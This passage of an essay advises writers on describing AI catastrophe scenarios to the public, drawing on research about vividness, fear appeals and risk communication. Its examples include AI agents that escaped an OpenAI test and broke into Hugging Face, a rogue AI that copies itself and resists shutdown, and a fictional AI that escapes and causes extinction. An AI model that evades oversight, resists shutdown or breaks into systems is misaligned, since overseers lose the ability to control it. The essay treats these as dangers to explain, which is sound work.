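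Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin (2011) make a similar distinction. They argue that vividness helps an argument when it is used for the central claim and harms it when it is used for the surrounding details. The evidence for this is weak, though the idea is plausible. Blondé and Girandola calculate an effect of 0.24 from that study, which could be due to chance, and across all the experiments they found no support for the theory that vivid details have to fit the argument. The advice is still worth following because it takes so little effort. In an article about losing control of AI, it is better to write vividly about OpenAI's engineers discovering what their agents have done than about what a virus does to the lungs, because a reader who remembers the virus still won't know why anybody would lose control.

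Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, found that vividness could help or harm a message, depending on whether it brought favourable or unfavourable information to mind. A robot with red eyes is vivid, but it may remind readers of films they know are fiction.

### Interesting asides and weak arguments

Harp and Mayer (1998) gave college students a passage explaining how lightning forms. Some versions included entertaining extras, such as stories about people struck by lightning. Students who read the extras remembered fewer of the main ideas and were worse at using them to solve new problems. Highlighting the main ideas didn't reliably help, but the extras did less harm at the end of the passage than at the beginning, where they did the most. Harp and Mayer argue that an early story about a lightning victim makes students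 think the passage is about injuries, so they try to fit everything else around that.

This probably applies to AI better than the advertising studies do, because the main argument is also an explanation that readers have to understand and remember. But a scenario that illustrates a step of the argument is relevant, so the warning applies mainly to scenarios that support none of the steps. The warning is also a good reason to put the argument before the story.

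Irrelevant details can also dilute a case, making it seem weaker even if readers remember all of it. In one study by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), trainee social workers read descriptions of various people and judged how likely each was to abuse a child. Worrying facts raised their estimates, but adding irrelevant facts, such as the person's job or hobbies, lowered them again.

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) found the same effect in drug advertisements, which have to list side effects in the United States. People who read that a drug could cause both serious harm, such as a stroke, and minor problems, such as itching, thought it was less dangerous than people who read only about the serious harm. They seemed to average the side effects when they should have added them. If a stroke scores 9 for severity and itching scores 1, the total is 10 but the average is 5.

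A list of AI risks resembles a list of side effects. A writer who warns that AI could end human civilisation and also make students lazy may make AI sound less dangerous than if they had left out the students. Suffering among digital minds, unlike itching, is an extreme harm that many readers find hard to believe, and these experiments didn't test the effect of adding such a claim. It would weaken the case in the same way if readers average how convincing the claims are, but it might strengthen the case if they focus mostly on how bad things could get. Averaging seems more likely for readers who already have doubts, and a hostile reviewer will quote the least believable claim either way.

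### The paperclip maximiser

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He wanted to show that a very intelligent system could have any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering. Paperclips were a useful choice because nobody could think humanity really wanted a universe full of them.

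The example was so successful that many people know it without knowing the argument. They think the danger is a factory owner giving a careless order to a machine that takes it literally. This invites the reply that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to know what he meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker made roughly this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). But a machine could understand its makers perfectly and still not care what they want, just as a teenager can know what his parents want and not care. The objection therefore works against the story as people remember it, but not against step two of the argument.

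Yudkowsky, who had also used the paperclip example, later complained that readers had misunderstood it. In his version, the makers never ask for paperclips. They fail to give the AI any goal they intended, and it ends up with the goal of making some tiny, meaningless shape. The glossary of LessWrong, the forum he founded, now calls such an AI a "squiggle maximizer". The new name prevents the misunderstanding but would puzzle a newcomer even more.

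Research on memory suggests why readers remember the paperclips. *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, by McDaniel and Einstein, reports five experiments comparing memory for bizarre and ordinary images. People remembered the bizarre images better when a list contained both kinds, but not when each list contained only one. A bizarre image has to stand out from its surroundings to have this advantage, as a universe of paperclips does in a sober article about computer science.

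The Hugging Face break-in now illustrates the same point better than the paperclip example does, because it really happened and the goal, finding out how a test is scored, was just as trivial.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, built to do as much good as possible, might punish everyone who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Fear of punishment would make people build it sooner, so it could start helping the world sooner. Yudkowsky angrily deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years.

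The ban made the idea famous. In 2014, Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2018, newspapers reported that a joke about it had brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together. Many people must have heard of the basilisk before any other idea from the forum, and the ban made it easy to assume that everyone there believed it. Yudkowsky later said that he hadn't thought the argument was right. He objected to someone publishing an idea that they thought could harm its readers.

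The basilisk depends on several strange assumptions. The AI has to be able to punish people who may have died long before, perhaps by creating copies of them. It also has to carry out the punishment once it exists, even though hurting anyone can no longer make it exist sooner. Most people who hear the story quickly notice this second problem.

The story also has very little to do with the main argument. The AI's makers succeeded in giving it good intentions, at least by their own standards, so the story gives no reason to think that AI is hard to control. Someone who refutes the story has not refuted any of the four steps, but may well feel that they have dealt with the whole subject.

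Roko's basilisk is probably the best-known story about machines inflicting extreme suffering. It has almost nothing in common with careful researchers' accounts of suffering risks, but if an article gives those risks only one sentence, some readers will fill in the rest with the basilisk.

### Two scenarios with labels

A group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of the following few years almost month by month. An invented company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and the story then splits into one ending where the AI kills nearly everyone and another where people slow down and keep control. The group described it as their best guess at what might happen, so unlike most scenarios, it was meant as a forecast.

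*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out that September. It begins with the argument, as Harp and Mayer's results suggest it should, continues with a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and drives humanity extinct, and ends with what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares say real events would differ from the story. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger player, where you can be confident you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you.

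The detail in *AI 2027* clearly attracted attention. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. But much of the discussion was about dates. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A critic writing as titotal published a long attack on the model behind the timeline. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The difference is easy to miss. If 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 85% chance that it is the wrong one.

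Criticism of the dates was fair, because they were a forecast. The criticism doesn't affect the main argument, which doesn't mention a date. But if 2027 ends without superintelligence, some readers will probably conclude that the whole worry was mistaken.

Some sympathetic reviewers of the book also disliked the details of its story. Scott Alexander, who had helped to write *AI 2027*, recommended the book but was less happy with the Sable chapters, which rely on a sudden technical breakthrough. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's case depends on a rapid leap in AI's abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. They can answer that the story is only an example, but a reader may reasonably wonder why they chose one that needs a breakthrough when they could have chosen any.

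*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is harsher about both works. It claims that *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to the public and that most people will dismiss the book's title, for the same reasons it thinks extinction messages fail in general. The paper didn't test either work on readers. It notes that few people were searching for "AI extinction" online, but its data end in 2025 and can't show what readers of the scenario or the book thought of it.

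Far more people see a title than read 200 pages. The book's title gives them the conclusion of the argument without the reasons, while "AI 2027" gives them only a year, which even its authors thought was probably too early.

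## Writing the short mention

A scenario in a short article rarely gets more than about 60 words. This is a reasonable order for writing them:

1. State the main argument.
2. Pick the step of the argument that the scenario supports, and make the connection clear.
3. Describe the scenario in one or two sentences of everyday words.
4. Say how likely people think it is, and who those people are.
5. Say that the argument doesn't depend on it.
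6. Return to the main argument.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on readers. It draws on the studies of detail and dilution and on advice from people who warn the public for a living, so a writer who knows their audience well may have good reason to change it.

### Where the scenario goes and what to call it

The main argument has to come before the scenario, but an article can open with something else, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which leads straight to the point that companies can't reliably control their AI. If it opens with a suffering computer, readers have to guess what the computer is an example of. In Harp and Mayer's experiments, entertaining extras did the most harm when they came at the start. An article about the scenario itself doesn't need to follow this order.

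A good way to check the second step is to try joining the scenario to a sentence of the main argument with "for example". After "we might not get a second try", a writer could give the example of a society that no longer needs its people and ignores them. Trillions of suffering programs wouldn't work there, because the suffering doesn't explain why nobody could correct the mistake. If the scenario isn't an example of anything in the main argument, it probably belongs in another article.

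Technical names often mislead newcomers. People who study s-risks use "near miss" for an AI that came close to having good values and may do terrible things as a result, but most readers will think of an accident that was narrowly avoided. British readers may take "lock-in" to mean a late night in a pub. The Center for AI Safety replaces "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", which is easier to follow. Names still help readers who want to look something up, so a longer piece can describe the scenario first and then add "researchers call this gradual disempowerment". A 700-word article can usually leave the name out.

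An online article can also put some of the explanation behind a link. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for groups that work on existential risk, suggests leaving detailed reasoning off a one-page flyer and putting it on a website. For a scenario, the linked page could cover the mechanism and the main objections. The caveat about likelihood has to stay in the text, because many readers won't click and some will copy the sentence without the link. A teaser such as "some researchers fear something even worse" is a bad use of a link, because readers who don't click will imagine something for themselves.

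The fifth step needs only a clause, such as "this is only one way it could happen". It's worse to write "Even if this sounds ridiculous, the argument still holds", because that invites readers to agree that the scenario is ridiculous. A writer should call permanent dictatorship a separate danger, since it relies on AI that obeys.

The sixth step is easy to skip when space is short, but a paragraph that stops after the scenario leaves readers thinking about starving landless workers or immortal dictators instead of about who should check AI before anyone builds it.

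### Saying how likely it is

Peter Sandman is an American consultant who has spent more than 40 years advising companies, governments and campaigners on how to talk about risk. His *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004) gives a rule for describing terrible but improbable events, which is never to say "awful" without "unlikely", or "unlikely" without "awful". An event can be both, but people tend to remember only one, because "awful" is a reason to take precautions and "unlikely" is a reason not to worry.

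Sandman thinks that people torn between how unlikely a disaster is and how terrible it would be act as if they were on a seesaw, and take the side nobody else is on. His best example comes from an American rule that made factories tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. When managers insisted that the accident was very unlikely, the neighbours talked about how terrible it would be. When managers pointed at a map and said how many people it could kill, somebody would soon ask if it wasn't very unlikely, and the meeting would end up telling the company to stop wasting everyone's time. If he is right, a writer who piles one horror on another will tend to calm readers by turning their attention to how unlikely it all is.

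This comes from a consultant's experience, not an experiment, and he says it applies only to people who haven't made up their minds. His advice to campaigners also seems to conflict with it, because he tells them to be as vivid as they like about how bad things could get. But he is consistent about probability, and says campaigners shouldn't claim that the worst case is likely when it isn't, or sound surer than they are. In CIDRAP's *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario*, he says George W. Bush made this mistake before invading Iraq by saying he was virtually certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, when he could have said that even a small chance was unacceptable. People forgive a false alarm more easily than a false reassurance, but they remember if the person who raised it claimed to be certain.

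The rule doesn't fit the main argument about AI very well. Sandman is writing about events that nearly everyone agrees are improbable, whereas Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The chance of losing at Russian roulette is about 17%, and nobody would call that unlikely. A writer who shares Hubinger's view would mislead readers by calling extinction unlikely just to follow the rule. The rule is more useful for a single scenario, which can't be more probable than the set of catastrophes it belongs to.

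Sandman's *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), which mentions AI takeover among other risks, warns that people round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". So if a writer calls the worst s-risks extremely unlikely, some readers will wonder why the article mentions them. "Much less likely than extinction" is better, because it gives a sense of scale and matches what 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni say.

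*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* recommends putting a number beside words like "likely", since people understand them differently, and writing "1 in 5 people" instead of "20%". The "1 in 5" wording works for diseases, where a reader can picture five people, but it is less helpful for the future, because there is only one future. For most of the unfamiliar scenarios, nobody has a number worth quoting, so writing "researchers disagree" is more honest than making up a percentage.

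When there is a number, readers need to know what kind of number it is. In April 2016, the *Atlantic* reported that an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. Sandman traces what had gone wrong:

- The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction so that it could discuss how much future generations should count.
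- The Global Priorities Project, a research group, wrote that the review had "suggested" this figure, and called it an "estimate" in a large pull quote.
- The magazine made the comparison with car crashes the centre of its story.

A critic on Tumblr noticed, and both the group and the magazine published corrections. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century, so an assumption made for convenience had become an alarming forecast. Estimates about AI could easily be misreported in the same way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure himself, telling CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". "Hinton guesses" is therefore more accurate and shorter than "experts calculate".

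### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a newspaper opinion piece is meant to win support for a law that would make AI companies satisfy outside inspectors before they build more powerful systems. Here is its central paragraph without a scenario:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than any person, but none of them yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. In July, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. People were still in charge afterwards, but they might not be with a more capable system. We usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find the fault and engineers fix it. But if an AI can deceive us, copy itself and resist being switched off, we may never get the chance to fix it. So before a company builds a more powerful system, it should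 have to convince independent inspectors that it can keep control, just as anyone who wants to build a nuclear power station must first pass a similar test.

This covers all four steps in 144 words. A reader could object to any of them, but would know what the argument was. The next version is about the same length and tries to make the reader care more:

> Several companies are racing to build AI that is more capable than any person. It could release a virus that kills billions of people. It could give a dictator a robot army that seizes his opponents and keeps him in power indefinitely. It could also create trillions of digital minds that suffer without end. Experts call this an s-risk, or suffering risk, and it would be worse than extinction. Some experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 10% to 99.99%. In July, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into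 another company's computers. Before a company builds a more powerful system, it should have to convince independent inspectors that it can keep control.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steps two and three have gone | Nothing explains why any of this would happen, or why inspectors would help |
| Three scenarios share 62 words | There is no room to give a reason for any of them, and the dictator needs AI that obeys while the virus and the digital minds suggest AI that doesn't |
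| Blood, robots at the bedside and an endless fire | These are what a reader is likely to repeat to a friend |
| "Experts call this an s-risk" | It sounds as if experts expect it, and the term is no use to the reader |
| "From 10% to 99.99%" | Guesses about "doom" in general now seem to apply to burning digital minds |
| "It has already begun" | A break-in that people were able to deal with becomes the first stage of hell |

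Most of the claims in this version are defensible on their own, because "could" is a very weak word, so an editor who checks one sentence at a time might pass it. But the claims are misleading in combination, and a hostile columnist would need to quote only the part about the fire.

The third version has one scenario, tied to step three:

> Several companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than any person, but none of them yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want. In July, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. People were still in charge afterwards, but with a more capable system they might not be, and that could be permanent. For example, companies and governments might hand so many jobs to AI that they no longer needed people, and strikes would stop putting pressure on them. Researchers disagree about how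 likely this is, and some expect people to notice in time. Even if they do, people could lose control in another way, such as an AI resisting being switched off. Because people might not be able to regain control, a company should have to convince independent inspectors that it can keep control of a more powerful system before building it.

"For example" connects the scenario to permanence, and the strike gives readers something familiar to picture. The next two sentences keep the scenario from sounding like a forecast or the whole case, and the last two return to the law.

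All this takes 56 words, more than a third of the paragraph, which leaves no room for the plane crash and the nuclear power station. It also doesn't fit the article's remedy, because inspectors could check whether a company controls its AI but couldn't make employers need people again. The first version is therefore better for this article. The third would suit an article about jobs that ends with a different remedy, or readers who keep saying that people could simply take back control.

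### In one sentence and in 50 words

Sometimes there is no room even for that. Here is gradual disempowerment in one sentence:

> Even if AI does what its owners want, people could lose their say for good once companies and governments can run without them.

In 50 words there is room for the reason people have influence now, and for the disagreement:

> Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes. If AI does most of the work, they may have less reason to listen, and people may permanently lose their influence. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and some expect people to stop it in time.

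A suffering risk is harder to shorten. This sentence describes suffering that nobody intends:

> If software can ever feel pain, people or machines could cause vast suffering without meaning to, though researchers who study this think the worst outcomes are much less likely than human extinction.

The 50-word version can also separate the scenario from the main argument:

> Nobody knows whether software could ever suffer. If it could, a company might run millions of suffering programs without realising it. Researchers who worry about this think the worst outcomes are much less likely than human extinction. Losing control of AI would be dangerous even if the AI felt nothing.

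More than half of those 50 words cover how likely the outcome is and how it relates to the main argument, compared with 15 in the version about gradual disempowerment. Cutting them would be risky. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, a guide from a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, tells volunteers to stress that AI doesn't have to be sentient to be dangerous. A newcomer who reads about suffering software next to a warning about losing control could easily conclude that only sentient AI is dangerous, and then dismiss the warning because they don't believe a computer can feel.

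### Some published attempts

The Axios explainer, published the week Coxon resigned, resembles the procedure in several ways. It first describes two broad routes, misuse and loss of control, in a few plain sentences each, and says that a rogue AI might evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. It then turns to probability, warning that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. It names the person behind each guess, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that today's systems can't make humanity lose control.

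But it hardly explains why companies can't just build AI that does what they want, so readers learn what a rogue system might do but not why anyone expects one. It also quotes widely differing estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear war. Many readers will probably repeat the 99.99%. The opening sentence, by contrast, claims far less than Hubinger wrote. It says researchers see a "non-zero chance" that AI will kill everybody in the next decade, which would be true even if the chance were one in a billion.

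A video about s-risks from the YouTube channel Rational Animations opens with the question of whether anything could be worse than human extinction. Its examples include galaxies ruled by warring tyrants and a sentient program accidentally left in agony and copied onto billions of computers. Before giving them, the narrator admits that such examples are speculative and can sound like science fiction. He also points out that people wear seat belts even though their chance of dying in a car accident in a given year is only about 1 in 10,000. That is a fair way to explain that small risks can deserve attention, because he doesn't claim to know how small the risk of these outcomes is.

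The video is less careful elsewhere. It defines s-risks as fates worse than extinction and then says researchers think they have a significant chance of happening, although the researchers who compare the two think such fates are much less likely than extinction. Viewers will probably retell the example of the program in agony. That may be acceptable in a video about s-risks, whose makers want people to care about such suffering, but the example would be a bad choice for an article about controlling AI.

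In 2020, BBC Future published an article about permanent totalitarian rule with "worse than extinction" in its headline. It opened with the question of how long Nazi rule might have lasted with better technology. The comparison gives readers a real example to start from, which a story about digital minds can't do. But it doesn't explain uncontrolled AI, and a reader could come away with only the idea of a Nazi regime that never ends. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the same scenario, calls it "as bad (or even worse) than extinction", but says that three things would have to happen for it to ruin the whole future and that no state has come close to such domination. A headline has no room for these qualifications, so a writer who knows that most people will read only the headline should make it milder.

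Several writers have tried to explain gradual disempowerment in plain language. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, written for the Guardian Weekly, Duvenaud (2025) describes a "more mundane way we could lose control of civilisation", in which people become obsolete. He starts with the familiar worry about rogue AI, says that the danger he describes needs no plot, and uses no technical name in his opening. His version is easy to retell, but he adds that it is "what happens by default" if AI and robotics keep improving, which Davidson, for one, would dispute. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of the article, *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, goes further and says that the danger "is unfolding". In contrast, 80,000 Hours says in its own summary that people disagree about how serious the problem is, a caveat that makes duller reading but takes only one sentence.

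### When readers think of films

Many readers will think of *The Terminator* whatever the writer does. In *Handling Common Reactions*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, suggests answering "this sounds like science fiction" with examples of technology once called impossible. In 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb said that no machine built from known materials could carry people long distances through the air, and the Wright brothers flew two years later.

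This reply is weaker than it seems, because scientists are sometimes right that something is impossible, as they are about perpetual motion machines. ControlAI also quotes the head of IBM as saying in 1943 that the world might need five computers. He probably never said it, and a sceptic who looks it up will trust the rest of the article less. The Rational Animations video makes a similar point with H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invasion from Mars, and neither has come true.

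When a writer mentions the second *Terminator* film, it helps to explain which part is relevant. The computer network attacks people because they try to switch it off, which is fairly close to what researchers worry about. The metal skeletons and the long war against human rebels are misleading, because a much more capable AI might not need robots and might not leave anybody able to fight.

*Gradual disempowerment summary*, from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, mentions *The Terminator* before the reader can bring it up. It describes a comfortable life in 2040, says "Terminator has not taken over the world", and then reveals that nobody has a job or any power. Mentioning the film helps there because the scenario is so different from it. In most short articles, raising the comparison first just makes the reader picture the robot.

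### Where the practical guides disagree

The campaigners' guides agree on using plain language and admitting uncertainty, but they disagree about where to start. The Center for AI Safety suggests starting with a shared value, such as wanting technology to work as intended. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends beginning with what AI can do now, moving to problems people already worry about, and ending with longer-term dangers. Either opening fits the procedure, as long as the main argument comes before the scenario. In conversation, the Center prefers to listen first, because someone afraid of losing their job may already be worried about losing control over their life.

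They also disagree about relying on experts. PauseAI tells volunteers to defer to experts, because the danger is so extreme that people's first reaction is to dismiss it. ControlAI supplies quotations, including Sam Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". The Center suggests that people explain how they themselves came to worry. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from heads of AI companies didn't convince conservatives, so such quotations can fail with half the audience. They also leave out Altman's reasons for worrying. Expert opinion is more useful in the fourth step, where the reader needs to know who thinks a scenario is likely, than as a substitute for the argument.

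ControlAI and PauseAI also disagree about dates. ControlAI suggests replying that the biggest companies say they are probably two or three years from AI that matches people at most tasks. PauseAI tells volunteers not to say that such AI will arrive in a given number of years. PauseAI's advice is safer, because "two or three years" goes out of date while the page stays online.

The hardest disagreement is about how much to say. PauseAI rejects what it calls tactical self-censorship, in which organisations protect their credibility by hiding how worried they are. It argues that if everyone does this, nobody is left to tell the truth. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public action and that campaigners should talk about nearer harms. Both could be right, since an honest message can still fail to get people to act.

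Sandman says that organisations that would rather avoid a frightening subject should be willing to discuss in public any scenario they take seriously enough to plan for in private. He wrote this rule for factories and health departments, but it suits campaigners too. It doesn't require them to put every fear into every article. A writer can leave s-risks out of a 700-word article about inspections because they don't help to explain inspections. But if a reader writes in to ask whether anything could be worse than extinction, the writer should say what they think.

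## Fear, hope and descriptions of extreme suffering

An honest answer about fates worse than extinction may frighten the person who asked for it, and so may an ordinary article about losing control of AI. That isn't necessarily a fault, because fear is a reasonable response to serious danger. But while some frightened readers write to a politician, others stop reading and avoid the subject, and a few may lose sleep or consider something reckless. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied when fear makes people act and when it makes them look away, mostly by using warnings about health risks.

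### A threat needs a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, proposed an influential explanation of why some of them fail in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, then applied it to public warnings about technology and the environment. In her model, people make two judgements:

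1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop paying attention.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

When people see a serious threat and a good remedy, they try to control the danger, as when someone worried about skin cancer buys sunscreen. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead. They think about something else, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or get angry with whoever warned them.

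Witte also expects a tipping point, where the threat starts to seem greater than the remedy and readers give up. If a reader rates the remedy six out of ten, an article that raises his rating of the threat from three to five would make him more likely to act. An article that raises it to eight would make him give up, unless it also improves his opinion of the remedy. A writer who adds a second catastrophe to an article, without adding anything about what could prevent it, risks pushing readers past that point.

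After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to calm people by telling them that their own reactors were safe. But Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations in which only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

The model is awkward to apply to AI because individuals can't buy protection from superintelligence as they can buy sunscreen. Efficacy depends instead on whether a law would work and whether ordinary citizens could help to get it passed. Witte lists angry protests by a reactor's neighbours among the ways people control their fear, but a campaigner would probably say that the neighbours were trying to control the danger.

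### What fear appeals achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended, compared with something less frightening. Vivid writing has about the same average effect on attitudes.

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect, in standard deviations |
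|---|---|
| Says that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 |
| Asks people to do something once | 0.43 |
| Asks people to keep doing something | 0.21 |
| Stresses both how bad the harm is and the reader's own risk | 0.39 |
| Stresses only how bad the harm is | 0.23 |

An experiment by Wong and Cappella, included in the analysis, shows how much a remedy can matter. Frightening messages about smoking had no effect on average without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). But most of the figures in the table compare different studies, which also differed in topic and audience.

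The strong form of the theory predicts that a fear appeal without a remedy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that such messages still helped a little on average, and they identified no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. This is perhaps less reassuring for messages about AI. Witte says people fall back on past experience when a message offers no remedy. A smoker who reads a frightening message with no advice already knows that he could stop smoking, but hardly any readers have experience of stopping a company from building superintelligence.

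Making a message more than moderately frightening doesn't seem to help. Across 21 samples from studies that used at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a modest gain or loss is still possible. A writer who has already explained that AI could kill everyone will probably gain little by adding that it could also torture people.

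The last row of the table matters most for suffering risks. A description of digital minds in pain makes the harm sound worse but doesn't tell readers that they are in danger themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only how bad the harm was improved attitudes and intentions, but the effect on behaviour could easily have been zero.

Psychologists still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a dispute going back at least to the 1960s, in which some critics maintain that they work only in very rare cases. Few recent experiments measure what people do after seeing a fear appeal. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were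 no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a milder one.

Frightening people can also make them afraid of the wrong thing. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an earlier study in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make them worry about diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures instead strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps they made people think of harm to children, which some already associated with vaccines. Similarly, a frightening article about AI might make readers who already associate AI with conscious robots more afraid of those robots.

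### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. One focused on the danger, one described promising ways to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The hopeful article was therefore close to what Witte would call a threat with a remedy, rather than a message not to worry.

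The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), 9% of its readers rated the existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 2% of people who had read nothing. Its readers were also a third as likely to choose 1. But people found this article less credible, which reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that hope is more persuasive than fear. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. The hopeful article seems to have done well because its readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work.

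By contrast, the frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less keen on a pause. This makes sense, since someone who thinks researchers are already solving the problem has less reason to stop them. Both the frightening and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months.

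Johanna advises caution. This was her first study of this kind, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so, as Otto pointed out in a comment, the hopeful article may have done well because it was better written. People reported their emotions after reading, so the link between feeling afraid and supporting regulation doesn't prove that fear caused the support.

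A newer experiment gives a reason to worry about frightening articles that call for safety tests. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that reading could change anyone's mind, they gave a separate "Doomsday" group extracts from three alarming articles. One extract warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The group answered questions before and after reading, and 97 people passed the comprehension test.

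These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if views changed with how likely they are if views stayed the same. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views on AI's effect on society had changed, and about 37 times more likely if views on safety testing had. The result was inconclusive for fears about losing control of AI.

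So the alarming articles may have damaged readers' faith in a remedy without clearly convincing them of the main danger. If that happened with an article calling for compulsory testing, its readers would be more frightened and less interested in the proposed law. But the evidence is thin, because the questions about testing and loss of control weren't the same before and after, and Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. Some of the apparent change may have come from the questions, which makes the 37 weaker evidence than it looks. The result for AI's effect on society, which rested on a single question, is more convincing.

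### Advice from people who warned of other catastrophes

In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019), Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University looked for ways to warn people about pandemics and other biological disasters that could threaten humanity. They interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, and also spoke to people who had warned the world about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change.

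They advise against using the most extreme scenario to shock people into action, because it can make them feel helpless. They recommend presenting moderate scenarios that make the danger seem "grave yet tractable", and including specific ways to reduce it. One person who had warned about climate change told them that audiences need to hear about solutions, or they decide the problem is too big and stop thinking about it. Another always ends his talks by saying it isn't too late to prevent the worst damage. Campaigners against bioterrorism called their version of this approach "hurt 'em and heal 'em".

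This advice comes from experience, not an experiment, and is mostly for people who want to influence officials, scientists and donors. It is more negative about fear than Tannenbaum and colleagues are, but both agree that a writer gains little by making a serious danger sound as terrible as possible.

Moderate scenarios are harder to find for AI than for pandemics. A pandemic that kills ten million people is a smaller version of one that kills billions, and many of the same precautions would help against both. The nearest equivalent for AI is an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which makes the danger believable but doesn't show that the harm could be permanent.

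A claim that the problem is tractable also has to be true. Hubinger says his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so a writer can't promise that engineers know how to do it. A writer can more accurately say that governments could stop companies from building one until somebody does. People who spoke to the Johns Hopkins team mentioned recycling as an action that makes climate change feel more manageable. But recycling does fairly little to slow global warming, and an action that only makes readers feel better may leave them less willing to do something useful.

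### Three beliefs and four rules

Writers on suffering risks also worry that a reader might decide human extinction would be good. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote its 2019 guidelines mostly to prevent this. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and some of them think preventing suffering in the distant future is the most important task.

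Vollmer and colleagues are afraid of a combination of three beliefs:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. A person should do whatever they calculate will have the best results, even if it breaks ordinary moral rules and nearly everybody else disagrees.
3. People should take their own beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

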